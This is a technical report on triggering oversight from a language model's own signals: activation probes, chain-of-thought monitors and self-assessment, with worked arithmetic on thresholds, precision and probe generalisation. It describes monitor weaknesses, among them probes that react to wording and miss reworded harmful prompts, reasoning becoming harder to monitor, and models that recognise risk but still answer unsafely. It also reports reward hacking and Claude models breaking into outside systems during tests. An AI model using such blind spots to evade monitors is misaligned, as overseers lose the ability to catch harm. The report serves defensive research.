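# Using a language model's own recognition of sensitive inputs to trigger oversight

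## What it means for a model to recognise a sensitive input

Companies that offer large language models to the public monitor conversations for requests that could lead to serious harm. Separate programs do much of this work. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude*, for example, describes classifiers, which are versions of the company's Claude model that check for particular violations of its usage policy during the conversation. Another approach uses the model that is already handling the conversation. A language model processes a question about an overdose differently from a question about train times, and the difference often shows in its internal computation or its output. A developer can use that difference as a runtime signal to call a stronger classifier, hand the conversation to a different model or bring in a human reviewer.

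A sensitive input is a request or conversation that could lead to serious harm or that calls for special care. In this report, a model recognises an input as sensitive, such as a question about an overdose, if something measurable in its internal computation or its text distinguishes that input from harmless ones. Recognition in this sense implies nothing about whether the model is aware.

### One request, three places to look

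Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her father has taken his heart tablets twice this morning, and asks whether he should still take the evening dose.

The model splits her message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a long list of numbers for every token, called activations, which carry information about what the text means. A developer can train a probe, a small classifier, on these activations to detect one property of the text. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained one on activations from layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta. Their probe turns the activations into a score between 0 and 1. The score should be high for the question about the tablets, and a system could have it before the model starts to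 answer.

A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought before it replies. It may note there, without being asked, that a double dose of heart medicine can be dangerous and that the family should ring a doctor. Another model can search the chain of thought for such remarks. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers at several AI companies and institutes, recommends more work on reading chains of thought for signs that a model intends to misbehave, and warns that the method is imperfect and may be fragile.

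After a model replies, the system can ask it to assess the conversation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with Claude. The system appends a short instruction to reflect on the safety of the conversation. Claude then states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a human should review it and whether Claude refused, with one sentence of explanation.

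These signals can differ on the request about the tablets without any of them being wrong. A probe for high stakes should react strongly to it. Claude's self-assessment checks for misuse, so it should classify the request as harmless, because the worried daughter isn't misusing anything.

Researchers also look for signs that a model recognises its own conduct. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, where a model earns a good grade by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. This finding makes it more plausible that activations hold usable safety signals, but it is not evidence that a model recognises danger in a user's input.

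### Sensitive, registered, refused, flagged

Any of four things can be true of a conversation without the others: the input is sensitive, the model registers it as sensitive, the model refuses, and a monitor raises a flag.

Sensitive inputs can call for different responses. The daughter needs an answer quickly. Anthropic likewise aims for nuanced replies in conversations about self-harm and mental health, where a flat refusal could itself do harm. Counting refusals is therefore a poor way to measure recognition, because a model that handled the tablets question well would recognise the danger and still answer.

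A model may also recognise a risk and still give a harmful answer. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models on 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public collection of adversarial requests. One outside model judged whether the early part of the written reasoning identified a risk, and another judged whether the final response was harmful. In nearly 80% of the unsafe cases analysed, the model had first identified the risk in its reasoning. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%. These are percentages of unsafe answers, so they don't show how often a model that recognises a risk goes on to answer unsafely, which may be rare. They are still encouraging for trigger design, because a monitor that searched the reasoning for signs of recognition could have caught most of the unsafe answers the model failed to refuse, though with an unknown number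 of false alarms.

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, a forum post on tests of misuse detectors, calls the underlying problem a lack of "metacognitive coherence", meaning that what a model refuses to do does not match what it judges to be harmful.

It can also be unclear whether a model's written reasoning shows recognition. *HarmThoughts* (2026), a benchmark for harmful reasoning, distinguishes a model that accepts it should refuse but overrides that judgement from one that argues the request is not harmful, perhaps because it is fiction or theory. The first leaves an admission in the text, but the second may not, so a monitor that looks for admissions could miss it. The annotation instructions in *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) require that the model "clearly understands that the request is harmful" and rationalises complying. Two teams could therefore classify the same transcript differently.

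Finally, a flag shows how the monitor classified an input, which may not reflect what the model recognised. McKenzie and colleagues wrote a message about fetching a food delivery through emergency exit doors, and their probe classed it as high-stakes. When they deleted the word "emergency", the probe classed it as low-stakes. We cannot tell from the score alone whether Llama had registered danger in the message or the probe had learned to react to the word.

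### Labels that do not match

Every study needs a list of inputs that count as sensitive, and each draws up its own.

| Work | Label | What the label covers |
|---|---|---|
| McKenzie and colleagues | High-stakes | The model's actions or outputs could have substantial real-world consequences, including medical or investment advice |
| Zhang and colleagues | Potentially harmful | The request may, for instance, violate Anthropic's usage policy |
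| Mao and colleagues | Harmful | The user's request has a harmful intent |
| Anthropic, on its classifiers | Policy-violating | The conversation matches one specific type of violation |

The daughter's question fits only the top row of the table. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) includes in safety testing both requests for harmful output and innocent requests that carry a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about a drug dose. Emotional distress also does not correspond to any single row of the table. Someone in despair may need a careful reply even if they break no policy and intend no harm to others.

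The choice of who labels the examples matters as much as the wording of the label. McKenzie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rate the stakes of each example from 1 to 10, then discarded everything between 4 and 7 and any rating given with low confidence. Their test sets therefore leave out the unclear cases that are common in live traffic. They acknowledge that their probes may have learned to detect what GPT-4o labels high-stakes, although human annotators largely agreed with its labels.

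### From a score to an action

A monitor is any system that examines a conversation, or the model's computation on it, and returns a score or a verdict. A trigger is the rule that turns that score or verdict into an action. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute names automated safeguards and human review as actions that monitoring can lead to. The simplest trigger is a threshold, where the system acts on every conversation that scores above it.

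Recall is the share of sensitive conversations that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are sensitive.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a monitor's performance across all possible thresholds. It equals the probability that the monitor scores a randomly chosen sensitive conversation above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. A monitor with a good AUROC can still perform poorly in deployment, where it runs at a single threshold, often one that allows very few false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues report a mean AUROC above 0.91 for their probes. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, their best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best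 language-model classifier they compared it with caught 55%.

Zhang and colleagues report 78% for Claude's self-assessment at the same 1% rate, but this does not show that asking a model works far better than probing it. One result concerns high stakes and the other potential misuse, and the models differ. The 78% is also a share of what a stronger prompted classifier flagged, so conversations that both systems missed do not lower it.

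A monitor is calibrated if its scores match real frequencies, so that nine in ten of the conversations it scores at 0.9 are sensitive. Calibration holds only for the mix of cases on which it was checked. McKenzie and colleagues balanced their test sets so that half the examples were high-stakes. On such a set, a calibrated score of 0.9 means odds of nine to one. If only one conversation in 1,000 is sensitive, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 999, a probability of just under 1%.

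### A million conversations

The rarity of sensitive inputs affects precision even more. If 1,000 of 1,000,000 conversations are sensitive, a monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will correctly flag 800 conversations and wrongly flag 9,990, so only about 7% of the flagged conversations will be sensitive.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
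| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,790 | 989,210 | 1,000,000 |

Only 800 of the 10,790 flags are right, a precision of about 7%. In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and a share *p* of sensitive inputs,

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

The same monitor would have a precision of almost 99% on a test set with equal numbers of sensitive and harmless cases. Its false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%, with no loss of recall, for half its flags in the million conversations to be correct.

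A company that blocked every flagged conversation would cut off more than twelve harmless ones for each sensitive one, which is too many for most products. If a flag only sends the conversation to a stronger, slower monitor, that monitor reads 10,790 conversations instead of a million, and users with harmless questions need not notice. McKenzie and colleagues similarly judge their probes and most of the classifiers they tested unfit to work alone where false alarms directly affect users, but promising as a first filter. For that role they consider false-positive rates of 20 to 40%, at which the probes catch far more.

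The acceptable false-positive rate for a screen depends on who reads the flags. At a rate of 20%, the million conversations would yield nearly 200,000 false alarms, which a second model could manage but a small team could not. Even the 10,790 flags in the table would take people about 900 hours at five minutes each. Improving the later stage would not catch the 200 sensitive conversations that the monitor missed, because they never reach it.

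Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search that followed this pattern. Claude models had broken into outside computer systems during security tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic ran a lightweight scan of about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, just under 2% of the total. The review found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity. Automatically blocking all 9.2 million transcripts would have been absurd, but the scan was useful for narrowing the search.

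The same episode shows how hard it is to measure recall outside a test set. Anthropic's earlier search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts with internet access that contained the fourth incident, and staff found this set only while gathering material for an outside evaluator. In live traffic, nobody has a full list of sensitive conversations, so a monitor's misses go unnoticed until another method finds them.

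### Why use the model under watch

The most obvious advantage of using the model's own recognition is that it takes little extra compute, because the model has already read the conversation. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed, and McKenzie and colleagues report that this takes six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model monitors of similar accuracy. Self-assessment takes more compute than a probe but still little, because the system keeps the model's intermediate results for the conversation in memory and adds only a short instruction and a few tokens of output.

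The signal may also improve as models do. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* argues that spotting misuse is itself a capability, so stronger models should catch subtler cases, and Zhang and colleagues expect self-assessment to improve with each new Claude for this reason. Written reasoning, by contrast, may become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what they write. From these two imperfect proxies, OpenAI concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) likewise reports, from pre-release tests, that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening.

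One worry about having a model flag its own sensitive inputs is that the model doing the judging is also the one being monitored. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, grants that small moderation models often lack the depth to follow a conversation, but points out that they are at least independent of whatever persuaded the main model to cooperate. A prompt that has misled the model about a request may also mislead its verdict on that request. The model must also be willing to report what it recognises. *Do AI models want to be monitored?*, another forum post, treats a model's readiness to flag its own misbehaviour as a disposition that researchers must measure rather than assume.

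A second monitor improves recall less when it tends to miss the same conversations as the first. Two monitors that each catch 80% of sensitive conversations will together catch 96% if their misses are unrelated, but only 80% if their misses are identical. The overlap for a model's own recognition depends partly on how a developer obtains that recognition. A probe relies on the model's activations, but it is a separate classifier with its own training labels. A self-assessment comes from the same weights that produced the reply, and the whole conversation, including any attempt to mislead the model, is still in the model's context.

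## Reading recognition from the model's activations

Building a probe requires labelled examples, access to the model's internals and modest computing power. McKenzie and colleagues trained theirs in at most two hours on a single GPU, after storing the activations.

### From labelled texts to a threshold

The developer starts with texts labelled 1 for sensitive or 0 for harmless, runs each through the language model and records the activations at one layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, each token has 8,192 activations at that layer. Developers find a good layer mostly by trial and error. When McKenzie and colleagues compared layers, accuracy on held-out training data rose until about layer 30 of 80 and then slowly fell. Kramár, Engels and colleagues also use a middle layer of Google's model in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

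A message of 50 tokens now has 50 lists of numbers, and the probe has to turn them into one score. A mean probe does this with a single list of learned weights, *w*, which has one entry for each number in a token's activations. Write *a*ᵢ for the activations of token *i*, and *w*·*a*ᵢ for the result of multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. For a text of *n* tokens, the probe's score is

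*p* = σ( (*w*·*a*₁ + … + *w*·*a*ₙ) / *n* ),

where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number into one between 0 and 1.

The mean probe counts every token equally. An attention probe learns two lists of weights: *v*, which scores each token as *w* did, and *q*, which sets how much that token counts. The share of token *i* is

αᵢ = exp(*q*·*a*ᵢ) / (exp(*q*·*a*₁) + … + exp(*q*·*a*ₙ)),

and the probe's score is

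*p* = σ( α₁(*v*·*a*₁) + … + αₙ(*v*·*a*ₙ) ).

Training adjusts these weights, without changing the language model, until the scores fit the labels. The usual penalty is −log *p* for a sensitive text and −log(1 − *p*) for a harmless one, so the penalty is far larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one.

The developer then uses a separate set of texts to choose a threshold. For a false-positive rate of 1% on 1,000 harmless texts, for instance, the developer picks a threshold that ten of them score above. Kramár and colleagues instead choose the threshold that minimises a weighted sum of false positives and misses, giving more weight to false positives.

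### Three tokens by hand

Suppose a model had only two activations per token, and the daughter's message about the heart tablets were only three tokens long. Let *w* and *v* both be (2, −1), and *q* be (1, 0). All the numbers are invented.

| Token | Activations | Token score (*v*·*a*) | *q*·*a* | Share (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dad | (0, 1) | −1 | 0 | 0.09 |
| double | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.24 |
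| dose | (2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |

The mean probe averages the token scores to get 1.33, which σ converts to 0.79. The attention probe gives two thirds of the weight to "dose" and gets 2.82, which σ converts to 0.94.

Suppose the daughter adds seven tokens of small talk, each with the same activations as "Dad". The average of the ten token scores falls to −0.3, and the mean probe's output falls to 0.43. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer flag the message. The attention probe's output falls only to 0.79, because "dose" still has far more weight than any other token.

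An attention probe can also give too much weight to the wrong words. In one text that McKenzie and colleagues examined, the most alarming word had a high token score, but the probe gave most of the weight to milder words around it and classed the text as low-stakes.

### Why the extra cost is small

McKenzie and colleagues calculate that an attention probe on Llama-3.3-70B takes about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate monitor that runs the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 takes about 16 billion, a million times as many, and one that runs the 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 billion. The probe also does not have to start again as the conversation grows, because it can keep running totals for the numerator and denominator of its weighted average and update them with each new token.

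These figures leave out the compute needed to produce the activations, which is reasonable only if the probed model is already handling the conversation. A company that probed a different model would have to run that model on every conversation too, and would lose most of the saving. When the probed model is already running, probing is worthwhile. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that simple linear probes detected jailbreaks (attempts to get round a model's safeguards) about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the main model's size.

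A probe can slow a live service by more than the time its arithmetic takes. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this slowdown in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, using Beam, a large model from the company Reflection AI, on four graphics processors. Their system held back each token of the answer until the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users, and the probe sharing a processor with the model, output fell by 4.8% and the typical wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Adding a fifth processor for the probe cut the loss of output to 0.6%.

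### The high-stakes probes

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on messages written by GPT-4o. When they asked it directly for high-stakes and low-stakes examples, the results relied too heavily on a few telltale words, so they had it write pairs of situations first, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, a teacher and her class discover that a chemical plant is discharging waste into the sea, while another teacher's class loses interest in a composting project. GPT-4o then wrote a message that someone in each situation might send, varying the language (English, French, German or Hindi), tone and length. The team removed unclear examples and some that a simple word-counting classifier could sort too easily, which left about 8,000 messages.

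For testing they took texts from six existing collections, most of them written by people.

| Collection | Contents | Test examples |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations with a chatbot, many with harmful requests | 2,984 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to elicit harmful behaviour | 1,513 |
| ToolACE | Synthetic conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 |
| MT Samples | Transcribed medical reports | 604 |
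| Mental Health | Social media posts, many about mental health conditions | 540 |
| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 |

McKenzie and colleagues compared six ways of combining the tokens. Besides the mean and attention probes, they tried the score of the last token alone, the highest score of any token, the highest average over any 40 neighbouring tokens, and a "softmax" probe, which weights each token by its own score. The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, all performing similarly well, and the last-token probe did consistently badly. They suggest that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation, which favours methods that take every token into account.

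The attention probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.916 on the six collections, compared with more than 0.99 on invented messages like those in its training data. The same 70-billion-parameter Llama reached 0.929 when asked directly whether a text was high-stakes. Probes on smaller models did only modestly worse, scoring 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.913 on Google's Gemma-3-27B.

The probe's AUROC nearly matches that of a monitor that uses millions of times as much compute. The gap is wider at a 1% false-positive rate, where the best probe's recall was 43% and the best language-model monitor's was 55%. The probes' recall at that rate was low on every collection except the medical reports.

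A company with a live product can label some of its own traffic, and McKenzie and colleagues tested how much that would help. They continued training the probe on a few examples, half of them high-stakes, from the same collections as the test texts. As few as 32 examples improved the mean AUROC, and with enough examples the probes outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter Llama. The initial training on invented messages still helped when 256 real ones were available. The team did not give its fine-tuned language-model monitors the same extra training, so those monitors might have gained as much. Still, for a company that has already chosen a probe, labeling a few dozen examples takes little work.

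### What the filtering and the labels do to the scores

McKenzie and colleagues' tests contained no unclear cases, which probably makes all the monitors look better than they would in use. A question about whether a mild rash needs a doctor, for example, is neither clearly high-stakes nor clearly trivial. Some harmless messages of this kind would score above a threshold chosen without them. The developer would have to raise the threshold to bring false alarms back down to 1%, and recall would then fall below 43%.

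GPT-4o's labels could make the probes' scores too high or too low. A probe that learned GPT-4o's quirks in training would score higher for repeating them in the tests. GPT-4o's mistakes, however, lower the score of a probe that is right, and at a strict threshold a few mistakes have a large effect. For example, if 2% of the texts labelled low-stakes were really high-stakes, a perfect probe would score them as highly as the other high-stakes texts, and the test would count them as false alarms if it flagged them. To keep the measured false-positive rate at 1%, the threshold would have to exclude half of these mislabelled texts, and with them about half of the correctly labelled high-stakes texts, so the perfect probe's measured recall would be about 50%.

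An error rate of that size is quite possible. McKenzie and colleagues labelled 20 texts from each collection by hand and agreed with GPT-4o on 87% of them overall, but on only 75% for Aya Redteaming, where many prompts depend on cultural knowledge. They agreed with one another on only 78%. Part of the shortfall at the 1% rate may therefore come from labelling errors and the vagueness of "high-stakes", which a better probe would not fix.

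### More labels and a narrower target

AI companies already use probes outside research. Kramár and colleagues' findings informed the misuse probes that Google runs on Gemini. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's internal monitoring, beneath a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent.

Probes in production run on much longer inputs than McKenzie and colleagues' probes did. Kramár and colleagues found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long inputs. They replaced the probes' weighted average across tokens with a maximum, so the highest-scoring token determines the result regardless of input length.

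Alfano and colleagues instead built a probe that keeps a running summary of the conversation, updating it with each token's activations after compressing them to 64 numbers. The probe has about 350,000 parameters, far fewer than a language model. It detects only cybersecurity misuse and was trained on more than a million labelled passages from long sessions in which a model writes code and uses tools. In a matched comparison, probes trained with one label per session were much worse than probes trained on labelled passages at locating the harmful request or reply, but slightly better at identifying which sessions contained harm.

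Each monitor's threshold allowed it to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in the calibration data. On new sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages, while Kimi K3, a large language model that judged the text, caught 72.7%. The probe also flagged more of the harmless passages, 10.8% compared with 7.2% for Kimi K3. The two caught similar shares of harmful sessions, 94.1% for the probe and 92.6% for Kimi K3, but with the limit set at 1%, the probe caught 80.2% and Kimi K3 caught 64.9%.

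McKenzie and colleagues' probe did worse than the best language model at a strict threshold, but this probe did better. The most likely reason is the training data. The probe learned from labels that a language model made by working through a series of questions about each passage, while Kimi K3 had one attempt at each passage and no special training. On short, isolated requests about cyberattacks, however, all three text monitors in the study separated harmful from harmless requests better than the probe did when few false alarms were allowed.

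A specialised probe works only for the model whose activations it was trained on and the policy used to label its training data, so changing either means retraining the probe.

### Rules built from small detectors

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, handle changing policies by splitting the detector into parts. They argue that a probe trained on a broad category such as hate speech also learns the category's usual subject matter, and then flags harmless conversations about ethnic cultures. Their system detects 23 narrower "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust, discussing tax or telling someone to click on something. A developer combines the elements into rules with AND, OR and NOT. The phishing rule, for example, requires the model to be creating content, along with at least one of three other elements: telling the reader to click or enter something,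 telling them to provide something, or personal information.

To train the detector, Rozenfeld and colleagues collected about 300 short texts for each element. They asked the model to revise each text while thinking about the element, and recorded activations from several layers as it wrote. They trained one small network to give each element its own probability, so it can detect several elements in a single token. During a conversation, the system records which elements have appeared so far and checks the rules against that list. On Mistral-7B, a small open model, this added 0.21 milliseconds to the 31.8 milliseconds each token already took.

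The tests covered nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams, along with harmless conversations on closely related subjects. The rules averaged an AUROC of 0.99, and conventional classifiers, each trained on the activations for one kind of misuse, averaged 0.97. The two methods differed more in false alarms. In the phishing test, the classifier flagged 35% of the harmless conversations, while the rule flagged almost none.

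However, GPT-4.1 wrote both the training texts and the test conversations, which may have made the test easier. The rules flagged 8.8% of everyday conversations from UltraChat, a public collection. If all of those conversations were harmless, that is 88,000 false alarms per million. The rules flagged 0.8% of conversations from another collection, DialogueSum. The wording of the rules may explain some of these alarms. A shop's newsletter that asks customers to click on a link satisfies the phishing rule, and the election rule covers any content the model creates about electoral politics.

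A developer can at least see which elements set off a false alarm and rewrite the rule without retraining anything. Companies can also share the training texts and rules, which are plain text, although each company must still train the detector on its own model's activations. Security specialists have shared intrusion-detection rules this way for years. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) still described the work as a research project when it went to the Black Hat security conference that year.

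GAVEL is less suited to flagging a request before the model answers. Many of its elements describe what the model is doing as it writes, such as threatening someone or posing as a human. A model that immediately refused a phishing request might never produce the elements required to trigger the rule, even if it had recognized the danger.

The detector seems to respond to more than particular words. It was trained only on English texts, yet it caught between 86% and 98% of cases across four kinds of misuse in Mandarin, with at most 1% false alarms.

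### Information present and information used

A successful probe shows that a classifier can tell from the model's activations whether a text is sensitive. It does not show that the model uses this information when generating its response. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that probes can succeed by detecting features that only correlate with the property of interest. The model's later layers may also ignore the information that the probe detects.

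How much a probe reveals about the model also depends on how simple the probe is. Activations preserve much of the text, including its individual words, so a powerful enough classifier could judge the danger from those words by itself. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Belinkov's survey, cites a warning that a complex probe may infer features "not actually used by the network". A mean probe can only add up what is already in the activations, so its success is better evidence that the model itself has judged the danger. For the same reason, Alfano and colleagues' probe, which has a memory and was trained on a million labels, may be the better monitor but weaker evidence that the model recognizes the danger.

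*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes two standard checks for probes. One is to give words random labels and train the same kind of probe on them. If the probe learns those labels too, high accuracy on the real labels may only reflect its ability to memorise. The other check, which Elazar and colleagues introduced, is to remove from the activations the information that the probe found and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

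In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) ran a detailed version of the removal test on a probe for whether statements are true. They told Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". They split its activations into thousands of components and ranked them twice, once by how closely each lined up with the probe and once by how strongly the model's answer depended on it. Only about 12% of the top components were the same in both rankings.

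When Tiwari and colleagues removed components that ranked high in both, the answer changed in 13 to 27% of cases, depending on how many they removed. Removing components that ranked high only for the probe changed it in 6% of cases, and removing randomly chosen ones changed it in 1%. The difference shrank to 12% against 8.5% when they chose the components on one half of the data and tested them on the other. Most of what this probe relied on therefore had only a small effect on the answer.

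A probe can also miss information that the model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping some parts of the activations changed the answer, even though probes could read little about the count from those parts. A probe that fails at one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model has missed something. The paper also found the reverse in the final layer, where probes could read the count from parts of the activations that no longer affected the answer.

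A signal that predicts a model's output may not provide a way to control it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) used probes to predict when a model would state something false, then tried to correct the error by adjusting the activations. The correction failed in all seven models tested. Poorly chosen adjustments could also explain this result, so it does not prove that the models did not use the information the probes detected.

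These experiments concern truth, counting and factual errors. A model may well rely more on information about danger, since developers train it to refuse some dangerous requests. A trigger only needs a score that is high on sensitive requests and low on harmless ones, so a system can call in a reviewer whether or not the model uses the information behind the score. A high score on the question about the heart tablets is therefore a good reason to check the conversation, but it does not guarantee that Llama will tell the daughter to ring a doctor.

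## Whether probes detect harm or only familiar wording

A probe could give the daughter's question about the heart tablets a high score for two different reasons. The probe may be detecting the model's judgement, encoded in its activations, that someone is in danger. Or it may be responding to wording, such as the word "dose" or a certain way of phrasing questions, that was common in the sensitive training texts and rare in the harmless ones.

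Both explanations predict a high score for the original message, so a researcher has to change the message to find out which is right. One variant keeps the form but removes the danger: "My father has taken the dog out twice this morning. Should he still take him out this evening?" Another keeps the danger but contains no question or alarming word: "Dad forgot he'd had his morning pills and had them again." A probe that detects danger should score the pill message high and the dog message low, while a probe that has learned the form would tend to do the opposite.

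### Near-perfect scores that collapse

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, ran experiments of this kind on open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one collection of malicious prompts and one of ordinary prompts, using the last layer's activations at the last token.

| Test texts | Correct verdict | Share the probes got right |
|---|---|---|
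| New prompts from the training collections | Either | Over 98% |
| Dolly, an unfamiliar collection of ordinary prompts | Harmless | 79–95% |
| HarmBench, an unfamiliar collection of harmful prompts | Malicious | 0–31% |
| AdvBench, another such collection | Malicious | 0.4–43% |
| Harmful prompts with the harm edited out | Harmless | 8–37% |
| The edited prompts, reworded | Harmless | 83–100% |
| Safe prompts from XSTest, with alarming words | Harmless | 20–60% |

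For the tests on unfamiliar collections, Wang and colleagues trained the probes on ordinary prompts from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions, and malicious prompts from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. Larger models did not help. When trained with ForbiddenQuestions, the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama caught 0.5% of HarmBench and 0.4% of AdvBench, far below the 50% expected from random guessing. It had probably learned a rule that gives the wrong answer on the new data, and that rule may have been based on grammar. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca mostly of commands, so the probe could have separated its training data by that difference alone and then classified the commands in AdvBench as harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test this rule, but their other experiments make something like it likely.

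Naive Bayes classifiers only count words and short word sequences. When trained on the same collections, they were right 84 to 100% of the time on new prompts from those collections, and mostly above 95%. A probe's high score on familiar collections is therefore no evidence that it detects anything beyond vocabulary. The score doesn't prove that the probe relies on vocabulary either, since two methods can reach the same score in different ways.

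The edited prompts are a more direct test. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt but kept the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classed 63 to 92% of the edited prompts as malicious, so they can't have been detecting harm or reacting only to dangerous words. The remaining explanations are the form of the request and perhaps the oddness of some edited sentences, which may have been unlike anything in Alpaca.

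GPT-4o then reworded the edited prompts without changing their harmless meaning, and the probes classified 83 to 100% of them correctly. Only the phrasing had changed, which suggests that phrasing caused the earlier mistakes. However, a probe that classified every reworded text as harmless would also do well on this test. Rewording the original harmful prompts and checking that the probes still flag them would rule that out.

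The probes also reacted to vocabulary. XSTest contains safe requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and the probes flagged 40 to 80% of these requests.

The failure did not depend on the choice of layer or classifier. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all caught less than half of the harmful prompts in AdvBench, although first-layer probes were right 94 to 98% of the time on familiar collections. The model has barely begun to process the text at the first layer, so the usual test requires little understanding. On the edited prompts, logistic regression and a small neural network scored 23 to 30%, no better than the original classifier.

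Wang and colleagues asked three of the models to classify the prompts, and the models were right at least 96% of the time on every collection, including HarmBench and AdvBench. The probes failed to extract a judgement that the models could make when asked.

### Training on many sources

These results may be too pessimistic, because a company would not deploy a probe trained on a single collection of harmful prompts. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) used 18 collections totaling about 105,000 texts, covering harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads, such as an email).

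In the usual test, Fomin trained and tested the probes on different texts from the same collections, and the probe on Llama-3.1-8B reached an AUROC of 0.996. In the stricter test, Fomin trained on all but one collection and tested on the one left out, repeating this for every collection. The AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop was between 8 and 16.5 points.

More varied training helps. Fomin's probe on the 8-billion-parameter Llama caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench when it had not trained on the benchmark being tested. Wang and colleagues' probes on the same model had caught at most 42% and 29%. But AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other, so a probe trained on one has an advantage on the other. When Fomin left both out of training, accuracy on the pair fell from 71% to 45%.

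Part of the difficulty comes from how researchers assemble the data. Six of the collections contained only malicious texts and five contained only harmless ones, so any feature that identifies the collection also predicts the label. A classifier using only the activations identified a text's collection with 89% accuracy.

To look for such shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses activations as a large number of features, few of them active at once. Write *w*ⱼ for the weight that a probe trained on every collection gives feature *j*, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ for its weight when collection *i* is missing. The feature's retention is

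*r*ⱼ = the smallest value of *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ over all collections *i*.

A feature with a retention near 1 is useful whichever collections are in the training data. Among the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% in Llama and 44% in Google's Gemma had a retention below 0.5, so at least half of each feature's weight depended on a single collection.

Removing these features from the Llama probe changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points, because other features compensated for their removal. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features cause the fall in AUROC. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the data and removing the activation directions that identify a collection, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points.

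Separate text classifiers also do poorly on some kinds of harmful requests. Meta's Llama Guard caught 97% of the plain harmful requests in Fomin's data but only 29% of the jailbreaks, with a false alarm rate of 3%. At a similar false alarm rate, the probe caught 65% of the plain requests and 60% of the jailbreaks.

### Asking the model to classify first

If a model can judge a request when asked, a developer might ask it and then read its activations. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) added a short instruction after the user's message, telling the model to begin its response by stating whether the input was malicious or benign. They applied the probe to the activations at the instruction's last token. The system then discards the instruction before the model replies, so the model never writes the verdict and its reply to the user does not change.

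They tested this on nine collections with malicious texts, leaving out each in turn, and compared several instructions to find out which ingredient mattered.

| Text added after the message | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify the input as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
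| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

*Change in AUROC, in points, compared with adding nothing.*

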